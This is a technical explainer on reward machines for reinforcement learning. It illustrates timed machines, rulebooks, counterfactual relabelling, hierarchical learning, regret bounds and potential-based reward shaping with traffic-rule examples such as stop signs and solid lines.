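In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) replace the chain with a clock. Any edge in their *timed reward machines* can reset clocks to zero and include clock conditions in its label test. For the 3-second rule, the machine would reset clock *x* when the car comes to rest. Crossing would then lead to "crossed legally" if *x* ≥ 3 and to "violation" otherwise. Clocks can also set deadlines, as in their taxi example, where the driver must pick up a passenger by the time a second clock reads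 14. If time comes in whole units, the problem stays finite because all clock values above the largest number in the machine's conditions are equivalent.

In these timed machines, the agent chooses what to do next and how long to wait, and the environment state doesn't change while it waits. This assumption suits a car stopped at a line, but a car moving at 30 m/s covers 90 m during a 3-second wait, so the designer would have to go back to short time steps for a moving car.

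The continuous-time reward machines of Falah and colleagues are for environments in which each action takes a random amount of time, such as crossing a junction in traffic. They extend an ordinary reward machine with a reward that builds up over time and a rate for each combination of machine state, environment state and action. The time a step takes follows an exponential distribution with that rate, so a rate of 0.5 per minute means two minutes on average. An ambulance, for instance, can have a higher rate with its emergency lights on. The machine state therefore affects how the traffic moves as well as the agent's reward. However, the edges still respond only to labels, so these machines can penalize a car for every second of delay but cannot by themselves require it to wait three seconds. Roy and colleagues say that no earlier extension of reward machines, including this one, handles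 fine-grained timing constraints.

Bozkurt and colleagues start from formulas in *signal temporal logic*, where the basic statements are inequalities, such as "distance to the vehicle in front is at least 20 m", and the operators carry time intervals, as in "always within the next 3 seconds". They translate each formula into an automaton with a clock and build the reward machine from that. The automaton can be in several locations at once, so its memory is a list of locations with a clock reading for each, whereas an ordinary reward machine stores only a single state.

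Signal temporal logic also gives a *robustness* score, which measures by how much a drive satisfies or violates a formula. If the smallest gap during a drive was 23 m, "always at least 20 m" has a robustness of 3, and if it was 18 m, the robustness is −2. Bozkurt and colleagues chose not to maximise the average score, because a few very good drives can hide many violations. For example, a policy that scores 30 on one drive in three and −2 on the other two averages 8.7, while a policy that always scores 1 has a lower average but never breaks the rule.

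### Exceptions and conflicting rules

German traffic law generally forbids drivers to cross a solid line, but it makes an exception if, for example, an obstacle blocks the lane. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, use this as their test case. A reward machine can express the exception with one extra state:

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
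|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane | crosses the line, lane ahead clear | Violation (end) | −10 |
| Own lane | crosses the line, lane ahead blocked | Passing | 0 |
| Passing | still in the other lane, obstacle behind | Passing | −1 |
| Passing | back in its own lane | Own lane | 0 |

The driver has to cross the line a second time to get back, and by then nothing blocks the lane ahead. A flat penalty for "crossing with a clear lane" would also penalize the lawful driver. The reward machine doesn't penalize the return because its state records why the car was in the other lane.

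Bogdoll and colleagues take another route, a *rulebook*. They credit the concept to Censi and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules together with a ranking, in which rules may be tied. Each rule assigns a number to a planned path according to how well the path complies. Bogdoll and colleagues have three rules: avoiding collisions ranks highest, and staying in lane and staying on the road share the rank below. In ordinary driving, all three count in full. When the car approaches an obstacle, the system multiplies the penalties for the two lower rules by 0.1, which makes it cheap to swing around the obstacle. (The simulator itself tells the system when an obstacle is near. A real car would need a detector for this.)

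A rulebook is easier to extend than a reward machine because each new rule only needs a place in the ranking. A reward machine needs separate edges for each conflict that the designer foresees, and ten rules make 45 pairs that could conflict. But a ranking has no memory, so it cannot express a rule such as "you may cross the line, but only after stopping behind the obstacle".

The ranking can also be too coarse. The exception is about the line, but because "stay on the road" has the same rank as "stay in lane", the factor of 0.1 also reduces the penalty for driving onto the pavement. Another problem comes from turning ranks into weights. Leaving aside some scaling factors, ten units of lane penalty weigh as much as one collision near an obstacle, so a long enough detour in the wrong lane could in principle incur a larger penalty than a crash. Under a strict ranking, no amount of lane-keeping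 would justify a collision.

A reward machine can be combined with a ranking of the rules, so that the machine tracks what has happened and the ranking determines which rule takes priority. In a general reward machine, for example, the reward function for the "passing" state could have a low lane penalty, and the one for the "own lane" state could have the full penalty.

### When several orders will do

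When writing staged goals as a reward machine, it is easy to impose an order that the task doesn't require. Suppose a delivery van has to charge its battery and pick up a parcel, in either order, before going to a customer. If the machine has the stages "charge, then pick up", a van that starts next to the parcel has to drive to the charger first and then come back. The policy it learns may be optimal for that machine but take a longer route than necessary.

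*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) generates the machine automatically so that it allows every workable order. The designer lists abstract actions, along with what each requires and changes. An algorithm then finds all *partial-order plans*, which fix the order of two actions only where one depends on the other. In the paper's example, an agent in a Minecraft-like grid can build a bridge from wood and iron at a factory or from wood and grass at a toolshed, and can gather the materials in either order. The machine allows every sequence that fits one of the plans. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal.

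They prove that the best policy for this machine does at least as well as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan, because whatever an agent may do under one plan, it may also do under the full set. Whether the policy is also the fastest way to reach the goal in the actual environment depends on the designer's list. If the list leaves out a way to build a bridge, the agent gets no credit for finding it.

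Varricchione and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with ten maps each and 10 million training steps per agent. Agents with the permissive machine had a higher median reward across all maps and plans than agents with single-plan machines. In one run, where the goal was to get either gold or a gem, the permissive agent went for the gem and finished in 60 steps, as did an agent whose only plan was the gem. An agent that had to build a rope bridge to the gold needed 63 steps, and one that had to build an iron bridge still couldn't complete the task at the end of training. Unlucky plans like that one explain part of the average gap, and a designer who happened to pick the right plan would have done just as well with a single-plan machine. The permissive agents also learned more slowly in all three tasks. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions,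 though a short list of abstract actions keeps this manageable.

Traffic rules often depend on order. A driver has to signal before changing lanes, so a reward machine that accepted the two in either order would be useless for enforcing the rule. The designer can make the signal a requirement of the lane change, so that it comes first in every plan, and still leave the van free to choose between the charger and the parcel.

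### What the law leaves open

Many traffic rules tell drivers to keep a "safe distance" or to do something "without delay". A proposition has to be true or false at every step, so somebody has to replace these words with numbers.

Headway and time to collision are two ways to measure how closely a car is following another. *Headway* is the time the car needs to cover the gap to the vehicle in front. *Time to collision* is the time until the two would touch if both kept their present speeds. Take a car at 25 m/s that follows 20 m behind a vehicle at the same speed. Its headway is only 0.8 seconds, but its time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. Another car at 25 m/s is 60 m behind a vehicle that is 15 m/s slower, so its headway is 2.4 seconds and its time to collision is 4 seconds. The first car is in more danger if judged by headway, and the second if judged by time to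 collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, consider time to collision the better measure of risk, since a low value always calls for an immediate response. It would be a bad choice for a rule against tailgating, because a car tailgating at the same speed as the vehicle ahead would never break the rule.

The choice matters even in a machine that needs no memory. All four states in Yan and colleagues' motorway machine depend on whether the car keeps a safe distance, so the definition of "safe" determines most of the reward. "Without delay" similarly needs a time limit. Changing that limit from 2 seconds to 10 would leave the machine's structure unchanged but make the car behave quite differently.

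Formal methods can check part of this work. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, translate traffic rules into a logic with time limits and then verify the result. They note that legal language often contains hidden assumptions, and call the problem of keeping digital rules true to the original intent "significant and unresolved". Verification can show that two versions of a rule are equivalent, or that a formula never permits a particular behaviour, but it cannot show what distance in metres a legislature intended.

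Abouelazm and colleagues found that neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF, two of the main safety standards for vehicles, defines safety in a way that a reward function could use. The engineer who writes the labelling function therefore decides by default what counts as following a rule, for example by assuming that a car within a metre of the line has stopped "at" it. A regulator or a court could later disagree, and because traffic rules vary between countries, the definition may have to differ for each place where the car drives.

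## How an agent learns with a reward machine

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to run ordinary Q-learning on the product process, an approach that Toro Icarte and colleagues call the cross-product baseline. After each step, the agent updates a single table entry, for the environment state, machine state and action it just experienced. The baseline uses the machine only as memory, so it treats a car at the line in "not yet stopped" and the same car at the line in "stopped" as unrelated states. The agent has to learn about braking and accelerating separately in each machine state, possibly ten times with a ten-state machine, although the car responds to the pedals in the same way in all of them.

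### Counterfactual experience

*Counterfactual experiences for reward machines*, or CRM, avoids this repetition. A counterfactual experience is a real environment step relabelled as if the machine had been in another state. The agent doesn't have to guess what would have happened, because it has the machine's transition table and the label of the step. After every real step it does the following:

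1. It records the environment state *s*, the action *a* and the next environment state *s′*, and works out the label L(*s*, *a*, *s′*).
2. For every non-terminal machine state *ū*, including the real one, it looks up the next machine state *ū′* = δ<sub>u</sub>(*ū*, L(*s*, *a*, *s′*)) and the reward δ<sub>r</sub>(*ū*)(*s*, *a*, *s′*).
3. It updates the table once for each *ū*:

$$q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',\bar u',a') - q(s,\bar u,a)\,\big]$$

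If *s′* or *ū′* is terminal, the target is just the reward.

Car B crosses illegally when it accelerates from (0 m, 2 m/s) to (1.25 m, 3 m/s), and the label is {crossed}. In this example, the three entries for this action start at 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. From earlier lawful drives, the agent already values (1.25 m, 3 m/s) in "crossed legally" at 6.56. This value is 10 × 0.9⁴, which is correct if the car arrives five steps later.

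| Machine state assumed | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet stopped (the real one) | Violation | −10 | −10 | −1 |
| Stopped | Crossed legally | 0 | 0.9 × 6.56 = 5.90 | 0.59 |
| Crossed legally | Crossed legally | 0 | 0.9 × 6.56 = 5.90 | 0.59 |

The baseline would have updated only the first row. With CRM, the agent learns from one offence that accelerating at the line is bad before a stop and good after one. The third row does no harm, but it is wasted effort because a car in "crossed legally" can only be back at the line if it has reversed.

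The stop-sign machine limits how much the agent can gain in this way, because a violation ends the episode before the car has driven the 15 m to its destination. A designer could instead make "violation" an ordinary machine state that gives no further reward, and let the episode continue until the car reaches the destination. The agent could then use the rest of an illegal drive to learn about legal driving, including the +10 reward, and the optimal policy would stay the same.

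Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that wanders into the office before it has any coffee. A baseline agent learns from this only that going to the office doesn't get it coffee. An agent using CRM also learns how to reach the office, which it will need to do once it has coffee.

CRM is a later version of *Q-learning for reward machines*, or QRM, the algorithm in the original 2018 paper. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. If the Q-functions are tables, the two algorithms make identical updates, because CRM's one large table is QRM's small tables combined. With neural networks instead of tables, QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM uses a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In a simulated box of bouncing coloured balls, the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed a much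 wider network, with three layers of 1,024 units, while each of QRM's networks had six layers of 64.

With neural networks, CRM usually works through a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the agent draws random samples to train on. The relabelled steps go into the buffer with the real ones. Training on them requires an *off-policy* algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. The popular algorithm PPO is not off-policy, and Sun and Lespérance got very poor results when they tried CRM with it in *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*. An action that the agent chose in "not yet stopped" may be one that its policy would almost never choose in "stopped", so the relabelled step is not a fair sample of what that policy does.

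Relabelling also works for other kinds of memory. Roy and colleagues relabel steps with different clock readings and waiting times, so that a taxi which waited three seconds also learns what a wait of one or five would have earned. This raised returns and shortened episodes in their taxi and frozen-lake tasks, even though they didn't relabel the machine states. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses relabelling with automata built from temporal logic, to offset the extra exploration that a larger product process requires. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines CRM with *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a place the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. Each recorded drive then yields two artificial ones for every automaton state. The two methods complement each other because hindsight replay can produce policies that work for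 goals the agent has never pursued, and CRM can handle tasks such as "reach the goal without touching anything red", which a goal alone doesn't describe.

### When relabelling is valid

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning, including that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The standard convergence argument requires each next state to be sampled from the true transition probabilities. CRM meets this requirement because the probability of reaching *s′* in the product process is *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which doesn't depend on the machine state *u*. A next state observed in one machine state is therefore an equally valid sample for all the others. CRM also makes the visiting condition easier to meet. The baseline has to try each action in every combination of environment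 state and machine state, whereas with CRM, trying an action once in an environment state counts for every machine state. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover neural networks.

The argument assumes that the environment responds in the same way whatever state the machine is in. This assumption holds if other drivers react only to the car's present position and speed, because the environment state already includes both. It fails if they react to something that the environment state omits but the machine state reveals.

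Suppose that a driver is waiting on the cross street, and that the environment state contains both cars' positions and speeds but nothing about the past. The driver lets a rolling car through 95% of the time, because it isn't going to stop, but lets a car that has come to a full stop go first only 60% of the time. If 90% of the agent's crossings are rolling ones, CRM pools them all and arrives at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% for both cases. The agent will then greatly overestimate its chance of being let through after a stop. The baseline learns more slowly, but it is safer here because it has separate entries for the two cases and would get the 60% right.

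Weather can cause the same problem. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) mention in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* that a self-driving car is more likely to skid after rain. If a reward machine records the rain to apply a lower speed limit, but the environment state does not include the wet road, CRM will copy braking distances from dry roads to wet ones.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies environments of this kind. In one, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and then tend to improve. In another, a pattern of past events makes congestion at a traffic signal permanently worse. Copying a step from before the change to after it would wrongly teach the agent that symptoms still tend to get worse.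 The remedy is to let each step update only those automaton states in which the environment behaves as it did during that step. At the stop sign, this would mean not copying steps between "stopped" and "not yet stopped" while another driver is waiting. The alternative is to add the missing fact to the environment state, which works for a wet road but is harder for another driver's expectations.

### One sub-policy per edge

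*Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines*, or HRM, breaks the task into pieces. For each edge between two machine states, the agent learns a sub-policy whose only job is to bring about that transition. A high-level policy chooses which edge to try next, and the chosen sub-policy then controls the agent until the machine changes state. The stop-sign machine has three useful edges, so the agent would learn to stop at the line, to cross it and to drive on to the destination. (Toro Icarte and colleagues left out sub-policies for edges that lead to failure, such as the one to "violation".)

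Each sub-policy receives the machine's usual reward, plus a bonus when its own transition happens. The designer can also add a penalty for causing a different transition. All the sub-policies learn from every real step by relabelling, as in CRM. The high-level policy learns only from the machine's rewards.

HRM often learns quickly because each stage is short and has a reward at its end. But each sub-policy tries to finish its own stage as soon as possible, wherever that leaves the agent for the next one. Suppose a delivery van has to charge its battery and then go to a customer, and there are two chargers:

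| Charger | Drive to the charger | Drive from there to the customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
| South | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

The sub-policy for "charge" sends the agent north, because it gets its bonus two minutes earlier there. The high-level policy cannot correct this, since the machine has only one edge for charging and therefore only one charging sub-policy to choose. More training doesn't help. CRM avoids the problem because its estimates include the rewards of later stages. To keep HRM, a designer could give the machine separate states for "charged in the north" and "charged in the south", so that the high-level policy could pick the better one.

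### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the three methods in several simulated environments. The office grid had four tasks, such as delivering coffee, delivering mail or patrolling four rooms, all without stepping on a decoration. The agent switched to the next task after each episode, and the researchers repeated the experiment 60 times. The Minecraft-like grid had ten tasks, such as building a bridge, with six runs on each of ten random maps. For continuous control, they gave the cheetah-like robot two separate tasks, with 20 runs each. One was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, and the other was to run past four markers to a distant point.

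| Task | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | Much slower than CRM | Quickly learned optimal policies | Fastest at first, then stuck below the optimum |
| Minecraft-like grid | "Hopeless" | Best final policies | Good policies early, often below the optimum |
| Robot, laps | No better than random | 9 laps on average | About 6 laps |
| Robot, one-way run | Worst of the three | 120 steps in some runs, but unreliable | Under 90 steps |

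The lap task has the same structure as the bus route between A and B. HRM trained the robot to reach each point as fast as possible, so it ran at full speed, overshot the point by a few steps and only then turned around. With CRM, the robot learned to slow down before the point so that it could turn at once.

The one-way run, which researchers designed to favour HRM, shows that CRM helps when the agent can complete one stage by accident while attempting another. The machine for this task is a chain of six states, and the large reward comes only when the robot reaches the last point. Relabelling a step near the start as if the machine were in its final state still earns nothing, because the robot is far from that point. In the lap task, by contrast, a robot that reaches one point by accident while heading for the other has a step that is worth 1,000 in another machine state. HRM gives a bonus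 for reaching each marker, and because the markers lie on a straight line, hurrying to the next one is close to the best plan.

These comparisons measure training in environment steps, which favours methods that compute more per step. At each step, CRM makes one update for every machine state and HRM makes one for every edge. On a single office task, the average run took 2.5 seconds with the baseline, 11.9 with CRM and 16.1 with HRM. With all ten Minecraft-like tasks, the times were 1.3, 49.2 and 62.4 minutes. Some of CRM's lead may therefore come from the extra updates. The paper doesn't include a baseline that replays its own real steps equally often, which would have shown how much. The extra updates can't explain all of the lead, because on the lap task the baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

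The underlying algorithm can matter as much as the relabelling. Sun and Lespérance repeated the lap task with ten runs per method and combined CRM with newer algorithms. CRM with Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, matched the older combination's performance up to 20 times faster and completed about 11 laps per episode, three more than the older combination. CRM with TD3 failed on every task, although TD3 without CRM could learn the easier ones. They suspect that TD3's deliberately cautious estimates undervalue the actions that change the machine state, but they did not test this. HRM did reasonably well with the cheetah-like robot and badly with a four-legged one that could move in any direction. Sun and Lespérance used the same settings throughout, so better tuning might narrow some of these gaps.

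### Bounds on the cost of exploring

Theorists measure the cost of learning by *regret*, which is the reward that an agent loses by not having followed the best policy from the start. Let *g*\* be the highest achievable average reward per step. After *T* steps, the regret is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

If regret grows in proportion to √*T*, the average regret per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so it halves when the agent has four times as much experience.

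Bourel and colleagues compare two learners that estimate how the environment works and then plan optimistically, assuming the best that the data still allow. UCRL2, an existing algorithm, treats the product process as an ordinary MDP. With *O* environment states, *Q* machine states and *A* actions, its regret is at most of the order of

$$D\,O\,Q\,\sqrt{A\,T \log T}$$

where *D* is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two product states that are hardest to get between, using the best route. Their own algorithm pools its observations across machine states. With 100 environment states, 8 machine states and 3 actions, UCRL2 has to estimate 2,400 sets of transition probabilities, and theirs has to estimate only 300. This relies on the same fact as CRM, that the environment responds in the same way in every machine state.

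For ordinary, deterministic machines, pooling lowers the bound by a factor of *Q* over moderate training times and √*Q* over very long ones. On some machines where each state leads only to a few close neighbours, these factors can reach *Q*² and *Q*<sup>1.5</sup> respectively. They are ratios between guarantees, so they do not measure how much faster an agent would learn in practice. Bourel and colleagues also prove that on the hardest problems no algorithm can have regret below the order of √(*DOAT*). Large machines can still make learning slow, even though *Q* does not appear in this expression, because the diameter *D* in their hard cases is at least several times *Q*.

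*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) studies tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps *H*. The machines may change state at random, as when a key card works only on some swipes, but the agent knows the probabilities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term of the paper's bound is of order √(*HOAT*) and does not grow with the number of machine states.

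Bourel and colleagues' analysis assumes that the agent can get from any product state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Their machines therefore have no terminal states. A car that has hit a pedestrian cannot return to the state before the collision, so their bound does not apply to learning on a real road. Lin and Zhang's restarts avoid this difficulty in a simulator, where a crash only ends the episode.

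### Exploration, penalties and neural memory

All the methods so far give the agent the machine state. Without it, the agent has to track the past itself, usually with a neural network that has memory. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested five such networks and one without memory in three environments, with ten runs for each combination. They also tested two *exploration bonuses*, which are extra rewards for observations new to the agent.

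In one environment, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid, and every step off the path sends it back to the start. With no bonus, the networks with memory succeeded in 14 to 20% of episodes. One bonus raised two of them to 56% and 63%, but left two older designs at 17% and 18%. The bonus makes the agent explore more of the grid, which helps only if the network can remember where the path went.

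Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs it, so the best policy stays the same. But without a bonus, every network's success rate fell to 0%, because the agents learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe until the episode ended after 128 steps. Either bonus prevented this collapse in the networks with memory, even though one bonus was worth only about a third of the penalty per step. In a second environment, a similar penalty caused no collapse, because the agent had nowhere to stay without a penalty.

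A car in front of a stop line can stay parked for a return of 0, while its first attempts to cross will probably earn −10. The product process helps by giving the −10 only for crossings without a stop, and with CRM the agent learns early that crossing after a stop carries no penalty. The agent still has to find the +10 at the destination by exploring. An exploration bonus could help, but it can change which policy is best and may reward the agent for entering unfamiliar situations that are dangerous.

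The invisible path also shows that a simple reward machine doesn't make a task simple. Its reward needs only one machine state, with +1 for reaching the goal, so giving the agent the machine state would tell it nothing about where the path is. The agent needs memory because it cannot see part of the environment, and a reward machine stores only the history that the reward depends on. (All three environments are small and have discrete actions, and the agents learned with PPO, so the experiments do not test CRM.)

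### Faster learning and safer behaviour

The experiments above measure reward, laps or success rates. Two agents that learn the same optimal policy will then drive identically, however long each took to learn it. If the labelling function counts a rolling stop as a stop, CRM will only help the agent learn the rolling stop sooner. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may forget to penalize a harmful side effect, and that reward machines do not, in general, solve this problem.

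Faster learning can still make training safer if the agent commits fewer violations along the way. CRM should have this effect for rules that apply in every machine state, such as not hitting anything. After one collision, the agent updates its estimate for that action in all the machine states at once, while the baseline has to learn separately in each. If an agent using CRM needs 20 collisions to learn to avoid a particular bollard, a baseline agent with a four-state machine could need 80. This difference matters for a robot or car that trains in the real world, but not in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody. When training time is limited, the faster learner will also be closer to the optimal policy when training stops. If that policy obeys the rules, the car will probably break fewer of them in use.

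However, an agent that has learned almost nothing may never reach the junction, and so never run the stop sign. A faster learner gets there earlier and more often, and could commit more violations in the first hours of training. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to count violations both during training and after equal amounts of it. The office grid would have been convenient for this, since every broken decoration ends the episode, but the published curves show only the average reward per step, which broken decorations and slow routes both reduce.

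## How reward machines differ from reward shaping

Reward shaping is another way to speed up learning. The designer adds extra reward to an already defined task, so that the agent gets hints before it first reaches the goal. A reward machine defines the task itself. If an engineer deletes the −10 from the machine for the solid-line rule, the agent is no longer penalized for crossing the line, and the best policy is to cross it whenever that saves time. Deleting a correctly designed shaping reward doesn't change the best policy, although the agent may take longer to find it.

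Rewards from a reward machine and shaping rewards are easy to confuse in practice because the agent receives only their sum. A designer may have added a reward of 0.1 for driving in the right-hand lane because the law requires it, or because they thought it would help the car find its exit.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping is always harmless in this sense. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the agent then receives, on top of its normal reward, the shaping term

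$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof can be seen by adding up the shaping terms over an episode of *T* steps, discounted in the usual way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the start and the end contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two terms cancel because they carry the same discount. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. If the task never ends, the term γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>T</sub>) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so the best policy is still the best. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*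 that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

The potential must be zero at every final state, or shaping can change which behavior is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the worthless goal has a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, then without discounting the agent gets 1,000 for the worthless goal and 110 for the good one, so it picks the worthless one. Giving all final states the same nonzero potential is not enough if γ is below 1. A potential of 5 at every final state adds 5γ<sup>T</sup> to the return of an episode of T steps, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement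 Learning*, add that the potential must also be zero where the training software cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the best policy. Later papers have explored the exception for designers who know more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes, for any given task, every change to the reward that preserves its optimal policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) develops a way to convert exploration bonuses so that they preserve the optimal policies, even though their total depends on what the agent does.

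The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping converged only marginally faster. However, it was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards, which made them easier to tune.

### Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly

Suppose a task has a reward of 1 for completion, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for entering an intermediate stage. If the agent can leave the stage and enter it again every two steps, then with γ = 0.99 the bonuses alone are worth

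$$0.1\,(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.0$$

Completing the task is worth at most 1 plus one bonus, so the best policy is to keep entering and leaving the stage forever. Using a potential of 0.1 for the stage and 0 elsewhere removes this incentive. Entering now gives 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and leaving one step later gives −0.1, which is −0.099 after discounting, so the two rewards cancel.

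In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. According to their account, quoted by Klassen, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Rewards for training driving agents can have a similar flaw. Abouelazm and colleagues found that many of them measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car earns the reward even while it drives away from its destination. They recommend measuring progress along the planned route instead.

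A reward machine does not prevent this mistake. Suppose a designer adds the edge from "stopped" to "not yet stopped" to close the stop-sign machine's loophole for cars that back away, and also gives a reward of +1 for entering "stopped" to help the agent learn. The car can then get another +1 by reversing out of the last metre, coming forward and stopping again, which takes four half-second steps at the accelerations used earlier.

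| From the moment of the first stop | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reversing and stopping again | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁴) = 25.4 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.9 |
| Drive on and arrive eight steps later | 1 + 10 × 0.99⁸ = 10.2 | 1 + 10 × 0.9⁸ = 5.3 |

The best policy never crosses the line when γ = 0.99 but crosses it when γ = 0.9, so a designer who tested only the lower discount factor would miss the problem.

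The usual remedy is to make the rewarded stages one-way. Here the designer can add a machine state called "stopped, then backed away". A car in that state must stop again before it crosses, but the second stop earns no reward. The machine never returns to "not yet stopped", so it can give the +1 at most once per episode.

One-way stages prevent the endless loop, but a bonus can still change which behavior is best, even if the designer didn't intend it to. The off-ramp machine gives +2, once, for reaching the adjacent lane. Discounting makes the +2 worth more the sooner the car collects it, so the car has a reason to squeeze into a tight gap now rather than wait for a wider one. The +10 for taking the exit gives it no such reason if it reaches the exit at the same time either way.

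### Computing potentials from the machine

The product process is an ordinary MDP, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies to it, and potentials can depend on the machine state. Camacho and colleagues showed how to compute them automatically. Their method treats a simple reward machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can pick whatever label it likes at each step. The value of every machine state starts at zero. The algorithm, which is called value iteration, then repeatedly replaces each value by the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value:

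$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\sigma}\,\big[\,\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\,v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\,\big]$$

It stops when the values no longer change.

Their example is the coffee task from the office grid, where delivery earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of "has coffee" is 1, because the right label would complete the task immediately. The value of "no coffee yet" is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both endings (delivery and a broken decoration) have a value of 0.

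Camacho and colleagues, and later Toro Icarte and colleagues, use the negatives of these values as the potentials, Φ = −*v*, so the potentials are −0.9, −1 and 0. The table shows the total reward, original plus shaping, for this choice and for Φ = *v*, which may seem more natural.

| Machine state | Event | Original reward | Total with Φ = −*v* | Total with Φ = +*v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | nothing relevant | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
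| | gets coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | breaks a decoration | 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Has coffee | nothing relevant | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| | delivers it | 1 | +2 | 0 |
| | breaks a decoration | 0 | +1 | −1 |

For instance, with the negative sign, an uneventful step before the coffee gives 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09. All the numbers in that column match those in both papers for this example.

Only the positive sign favours progress at every step. The reward for getting the coffee is 0.09 higher than for wandering, the reward for delivering it is 0.1 higher than for wandering, and breaking a decoration always gets the lowest reward. No reward in the column is above zero, but the agent only has to compare them. Müller and Kudenko describe the same pattern for ordinary MDPs, where using the true optimal values as potentials gives every optimal action a total of zero and every other action less.

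With the negative sign, an agent without coffee gets more reward for wandering than for picking up the coffee, and more still for breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that the negative sign encourages the agent to move towards completion, which is true of the final delivery but not of the step from one stage to the next. Delivery doubles the total reward to 2, and the agent also gets slightly more reward while waiting to deliver the coffee than while waiting to get it.

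Camacho and colleagues acknowledge that shaping rewards the agent for breaking decorations, but they argue that the agent gets this reward only once, whereas it can accumulate reward by avoiding the decorations. However, wandering forever without coffee earns a discounted total of 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as breaking a decoration at the first step. Shaping instead preserves the optimal policy because its terms cancel in the sum, so every course of action collects 0.9 from shaping and only a delivery adds any of the original reward.

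The choice of sign can change how much a single traffic offence affects the reward. In the stop-sign machine with γ = 0.9, the value of "not yet stopped" is 8.1.

| Event in "not yet stopped" | Original reward | Total with Φ = −*v* | Total with Φ = +*v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0 | +0.81 | −0.81 |
| Crosses without stopping | −10 | −1.9 | −18.1 |

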